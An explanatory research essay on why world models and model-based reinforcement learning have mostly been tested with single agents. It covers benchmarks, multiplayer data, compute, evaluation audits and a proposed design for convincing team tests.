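Researchers who build multiplayer world models often remark that their field has studied one agent at a time. Hu and colleagues write that most existing world models take a single agent's point of view and treat all other agents as part of the environment. *Solaris*, from February 2026, mentions only one earlier video model that could simulate several agents, and it was trained on a single track of the 2004 racing game *Gran Turismo 4*. Both teams have a reason to stress this gap because they built their models to fill it, and neither counted papers to measure it.

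### The record since 2018

A table of well-known systems gives a rough check. The first six rows are the control systems that Zidan and colleagues name as milestones at the start of their survey, with the third and fourth versions representing the Dreamer family. The next four are the team systems that Ye and colleagues name when describing model-based team learning. WHAM and MIRA, the models of recorded team matches, come last. The table omits three general video generators that Zidan and colleagues also list, Sora, Cosmos and Genie, because they have no set task.

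| System | Year | Tasks | Learning agents | Opponents | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's agent | 2018 | Dodging fireballs in *Doom* | One | Monsters run by the game | Training |
| PlaNet | 2018 | Simulated robot bodies | One | None | Search |
| MuZero | 2019 | Go, chess, shogi, Atari | One | Itself in board games, built-in programs in Atari | Search |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | More than 150 tasks | One | Built-in programs | Training |
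| V-JEPA 2 | 2025 | Moving objects with a robot arm | One | None | Search |
| Dreamer 4 | 2025 | Diamonds in *Minecraft* | One | None that learn | Training |
| MAMBA | 2022 | SMAC, train scheduling | A team | Scripted | Training |
| MAZero | 2024 | SMAC | A team | Scripted | Search |
| MARIE | 2025 | SMAC | A team | Scripted | Training |
| DIMA | 2025 | Simulated robot bodies and hands | A team | None | Training |
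| WHAM | 2025 | *Bleeding Edge* | None (one player's controls) | Generated by the model | Video |
| MIRA | 2026 | *Rocket League* | None (four players' controls) | Recorded bots | Video |

The table includes team systems on purpose, so the share of its rows with one agent can't be used to estimate the share of papers with one agent. Every milestone system in the table had a single learner, and only MuZero faced an opponent that improved. The team systems faced scripted opponents or none. Dyna-PSRO and LAMIR, which are on neither list, trained against learning opponents, but with one player on each side.

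The focus on single-agent tests is changing fastest for video models. By July 2026, Hu and colleagues had listed seven papers from that year, including *Solaris*, on models that take several agents' actions as input. The papers cover grid worlds with up to seven agents, *Minecraft*, *Doom*, cooperative games and robot arms.

### Inherited benchmarks

A real obstacle to multi-agent research is not necessarily the reason researchers chose other problems. The best evidence that an obstacle influenced their choice comes from researchers who report that it held them up, and some have reported this about benchmarks and data.

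*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned Atari games into a standard test and listed model learning and model-based planning among its uses. Many of the games have a two-player mode, but the software accepted only one player's actions. For *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), researchers had to rewrite the published code for learning Atari games so that two agents could play Pong against each other. The original code could connect only one player to the emulator, and the new version sent two sets of actions and returned two sets of rewards.

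*Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment* (Black, Terry and Santos, 2020) introduced a general version with 18 multiplayer games. One of them, *Video Olympics*, has two-against-two versions of Pong and volleyball, which are close to Ana and Ben's match. For the eight years before that, anyone who wanted a multiplayer Atari test had to build it. The lack of a ready-made test can't explain why DreamerV3 and the agents on the Atari 100k benchmark, which came later, still played the single-player games. Researchers may have kept using those games because they can compare a new agent on Atari 100k with years of published scores, but this is conjecture.

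DeepMind Control, the suite of simulated bodies on which PlaNet was tested, likewise has one controller for each body. Some team benchmarks divide a single-agent task among several agents. In MAMuJoCo, which Zou and colleagues used, the agents share control of a robot body. They have to coordinate, but they have no opponent and no reason to hide anything from each other.

Research on cooperative teams has relied on a few environments. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) examined 75 papers and found that 37 used SMAC and 33 used MPE, a set of simple two-dimensional tasks. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports that half of those papers used only one environment and another 30% used two. It adds that the *StarCraft II* engine, which SMAC runs on, does not support self-play between two teams without a lot of engineering. This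 is probably the most direct explanation for the "Scripted" entries in the table, because researchers who chose SMAC got an opponent that could not learn.

### Recordings of one player

A model that learns from recordings needs data on what every player did. Of the nine gameplay datasets that Ma and colleagues compare, four have synchronised views of several players in the same match, one has them in part, and four follow a single player. The single-player group includes 95 hours of *Counter-Strike* deathmatch, a mode with many opponents, but their screens and controls are missing from the data.

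*Solaris* shows how much work it takes to collect multiplayer data. No existing *Minecraft* tool combined multiple players, programmed bots, and images. Mineflayer could run several bots but could not render images, so the team paired each bot with a second copy of the game that mirrored its movements and recorded what it would have seen. To the team's knowledge, this produced the first multiplayer *Minecraft* dataset with recorded actions that was suitable for machine learning.

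Permission to share data can also be a problem. *MultiWorld* (2026), which models several players and several camera views, uses more than 100 hours of human play with synchronised keyboard and mouse actions. Its developers plan to release only a subset, from one chapter of the cooperative game *It Takes Two*, citing "external constraints".

The lack of recordings that include every player's actions explains much of why video models have been tested mostly with one agent. Each of WHAM's recordings, for example, has only one player's controls. This isn't an obstacle for agents like Dreamer and MuZero, which collect their own data by playing, because a simulator can easily log everyone's actions.

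### Slow models and fast simulators

Model-based methods for teams have been slow to train. Ye and colleagues write that recent ones can be several orders of magnitude slower than model-free methods, and that training commonly takes days. The usual way to speed it up is to use a large cluster. SpeedyZero, one of the systems they cite, ran on dozens of GPUs and hundreds of processors, which most university groups don't have.

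Slow training could matter because careful experiments need many runs. Liu and colleagues trained MAZero ten times on each of eight maps, 80 runs in total. If each run took a week, one machine would need a year and a half. Ye and colleagues have since cut the time by a factor of about 16. Nobody has shown that slow training kept researchers away, though, and DreamerV3's tenfold disadvantage against PPO did not stop single-agent research.

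Meanwhile, simulators have become very fast. The JaxMARL library runs both the game and the learning on a GPU. It includes SMAX, the battles modelled on SMAC that Ye and colleagues used. Rutherford and colleagues measured how many steps per second each game ran with agents acting at random.

| Game | Original, one copy | GPU version, one copy | GPU version, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots a side | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |
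| 27 Marines against 30 | 27 | 150 | 190,000 |
| Spreading out over landmarks (MPE) | 83,000 | 5,500 | 40 million |

Most of the gain comes from running thousands of copies at once. A single copy of the landmark game is slower on the GPU. Training also speeds up, with one PPO run 31 times faster on SMAX than on SMAC. The library also completed 1,024 QMIX runs in parallel on the landmark game in 198 seconds, or about a fifth of a second each, while an older library took 70 minutes for one.

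World models reduce how much experience an agent needs from its environment, but multi-agent simulators can generate experience very quickly. SMAX can produce roughly as many steps in one second as MATCHA, the faster successor to MAZero, processes in twelve hours. A model-free PPO run on SMAX took ten minutes. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that learned models should matter most where each action is expensive, as with robots, laboratory work or the training of other AI systems.

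Today's team benchmarks take little compute to run, which weakens the case for using a world model on them. But this does not explain why most tests have had one agent, because Atari games also take little compute, and world-model researchers have used them for years.

Access to a simulator's source code can even remove the need for training. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of several environments. Codex wrote a program to control each unit, tried it in the game and revised it. The table gives the number of game steps each method took to reach an 80% win rate, counting all of Codex's trials.

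| SMAC map | Codex's program | QMIX (model-free) | MBVD (world model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 19,409 | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 27,413 (2 of 3 runs) | 490,910 | 320,452 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 70,711 | Never | 972,874 (1 of 3 runs) |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings (corridor) | 47,744 | Never | 2,002,383 (1 of 3 runs) |

Codex's programs won at least 99.3% of battles on three of the maps, and their final results were worse than those of both learning methods only with the Marines. The programs' rules are short. In one battle, a Stalker retreats when an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 units, or within 5.7 units if the Stalker has just fired. This is kiting, a tactic that some MA-JEPA runs never learned. The team's five Zealots all rank the enemies in view by the same formula, so they tend to attack the same target without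 communicating.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the programs with stronger team models such as MARIE or MAZero, and GPT-6 Astra had probably read about *StarCraft* tactics before it saw the code. Still, a handful of fixed rules was enough in SMAC, even though each unit's program saw only what that unit could see. This makes sense given that the enemy also follows a fixed routine. The Stalkers would need a new rule against a team that had studied their 2.8-unit rule.

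### Partners, opponents and theory

An agent's score against other learners depends on which learners it faces. Black and colleagues point out that comparing policies in a competitive game requires a match or a tournament. They used a random opponent for their own baselines, and even then the trained agent did significantly worse than a random one in *Joust* and *Wizard of Wor*.

The number of matches needed to compare programs also grows quickly in multi-agent tests. Ten single-agent programs need ten sets of test games, but ten programs that play one-on-one need 45 pairings. If they play two against two in every combination, there are 630 different matches, and an eleventh program adds 360 more. Researchers also need working copies of everyone else's programs to play these matches, whereas they can copy an Atari score from a paper. No one seems to have reported dropping a multi-agent test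 because of these difficulties, so their influence is conjecture.

Researchers most readily explain the lack of multi-agent tests by pointing to theoretical difficulties. *MetaMind* (2026), which presents a world model for several agents, argues that earlier models failed at multi-agent planning because other agents adapt, goals differ between agents, and each agent sees only part of the situation. Leroy-Stone similarly complains that most models reduce a teammate's behaviour to undifferentiated noise. These obstacles are real, and complexity results show how hard the worst cases are. But they explain weak results better than missing tests, since model-free agents also face changing opponents and hidden information, and researchers still tested them in *Dota 2*. One theoretical difficulty is specific to world models, which need data on joint actions that no sensible player would choose.

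Researchers may also have started with one agent because it is the simpler case. *Solaris* and MIRA both began from single-player video. This explanation would fit the burst of multiplayer models in 2026, but it is a guess about motives.

### An audit of predictions about people

Even when a system interacts with others, its designers may never check whether it predicted their behavior correctly. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for such checks in work on social world models, which predict how another agent will respond. For example, a negotiation assistant might compare conceding with restating its offer by predicting the other person's reply to each.

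Jiang and Wang wanted experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose the action, a real person responded, and the researchers compared the model's forecast with that response. Choosing the action matters because people may concede when they already expect a deal, so a model trained on recorded talks can learn that concessions come before agreements without learning whether a concession would help. Yu and colleagues made the same argument about video models.

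They classified 113 works from 1999 to 2026 by main evaluation. Seven had no evaluation that could be scored, and the other 106 divide as follows.

| What the main evaluation measured | Works |
|---|---|
| Whether the system reached its goal | 40 |
| Predictions of what followed recorded actions | 32 |
| What another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| A real person's response to an action that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

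Only two of the nine also scored a proper forecast of the response. In one, by Travis Mandel and colleagues (2014), an educational game picked the next tutoring step at random and a model predicted what the learner would do. In the other, by Harold Soh and colleagues (2020), people watched a robot succeed or fail at randomly assigned tasks, and a model predicted how much they would trust it with other tasks. Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the 25 works that used large language models, and none met all three conditions.

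The audit has limits, most of which Jiang and Wang state themselves. Language models proposed the first classifications, and one author, who knew the hypothesis, reviewed them all. A second author graded the decisive cases without seeing those classifications and agreed on seven of the nine studies, including the two that qualified. The authors widened the written inclusion rule after collecting the works. Both qualifying studies turned up only in a last, targeted search, so there may be others, and the counts describe only this sample.

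The audit also concerns people's responses rather than team games, so a team that plays only against programs could not pass it, however well its researchers tested it. Two systems in the sample show how testing varies in team settings. MAMBA's developers reported win rates but no score for any prediction about another agent. COMBO's developers tested how often it correctly guessed an unfamiliar partner's next action, which was 75.8% of the time with two agents and 64.6% with three.

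Scoring a model's forecasts would not replace scoring how well an agent plays when it plans with the model. In the study of the educational game, a change that improved the model's predictions on held-out learners led to a policy that earned less reward. To see how this can happen, suppose Ana actually wins 60% of points with a lob and 50% with a smash. A crude model predicts 30% and 20%, and a much better one predicts 54% and 55%. The crude model is off by 30 points on both shots, while the better one is off by only 6 and 5. But an agent planning with the better model would choose the smash, because that model ranks the two shots in the wrong order, and an agent planning with the crude model would choose the lob.

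### What a convincing team test would contain

The opponents would have to learn. Both teams could train in SMAX, which Rutherford and colleagues designed partly to allow self-play. Researchers would then freeze each team and train new opponents against it for a fixed number of hours. This would test how easily each team can be exploited and expose any team that had only learned the habits of the opponents it trained against.

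Each agent would also play with partners it had not trained with. The easiest version mixes agents from separate training runs of the same method. A harder version adds agents trained by other methods, scripted players, and policies that imitate the human players in Ma and colleagues' recordings. The results should include both the win rate and how much it falls when an unfamiliar partner replaces a familiar one.

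A model-free team would get the same hardware, training hours and time per move as the model-based team. Equal hours would favour the model-free team in a fast simulator, so the researchers should also compare the teams after equal numbers of training matches. They should test the model-based team with its planning switched off too, as Liu and colleagues did with MAZero. With 1,000 test matches per comparison, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. Differences between training runs are usually larger than that, so ten runs per method would be more informative than ten times as many matches.

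A world model's predictions need a score separate from task success. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) catalogued 160 benchmarks in robotics and world modelling and found that they rarely connect the two. Of these, 113 score task success, 43 score predictions, and only four turn a prediction into action and score the outcome. Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare a world-model agent with one that acts directly.

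Jiang and Wang propose an experiment on negotiation that would adapt well to a match. At randomly chosen moments, the researchers would replace Ana's shot with one drawn at random. Before she plays it, the model would forecast the probability p that Carla moves to the net. The forecast would be graded with the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if Carla moves to the net and 0 if she doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if she does and 0.49 if she doesn't.

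The model would have to beat two simpler predictors. Beating one that is given the rally so far but not Ana's shot would show that the model has learned how Carla responds to the shot, and beating one that is given only the shot would show that the model takes the situation into account. The researchers would then repeat the test against opponents from outside the training group, where a model that has memorised its training opponents should do badly.

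If a team wins when both teams train on the same number of matches but loses when both train for the same number of hours, its model is worth using on robots or against people, but not in a fast simulator. If the model's forecasts beat both simple predictors but the team plays no better than the model-free team, the weakness is probably in the planner or the value function, and a more accurate model would not help much.
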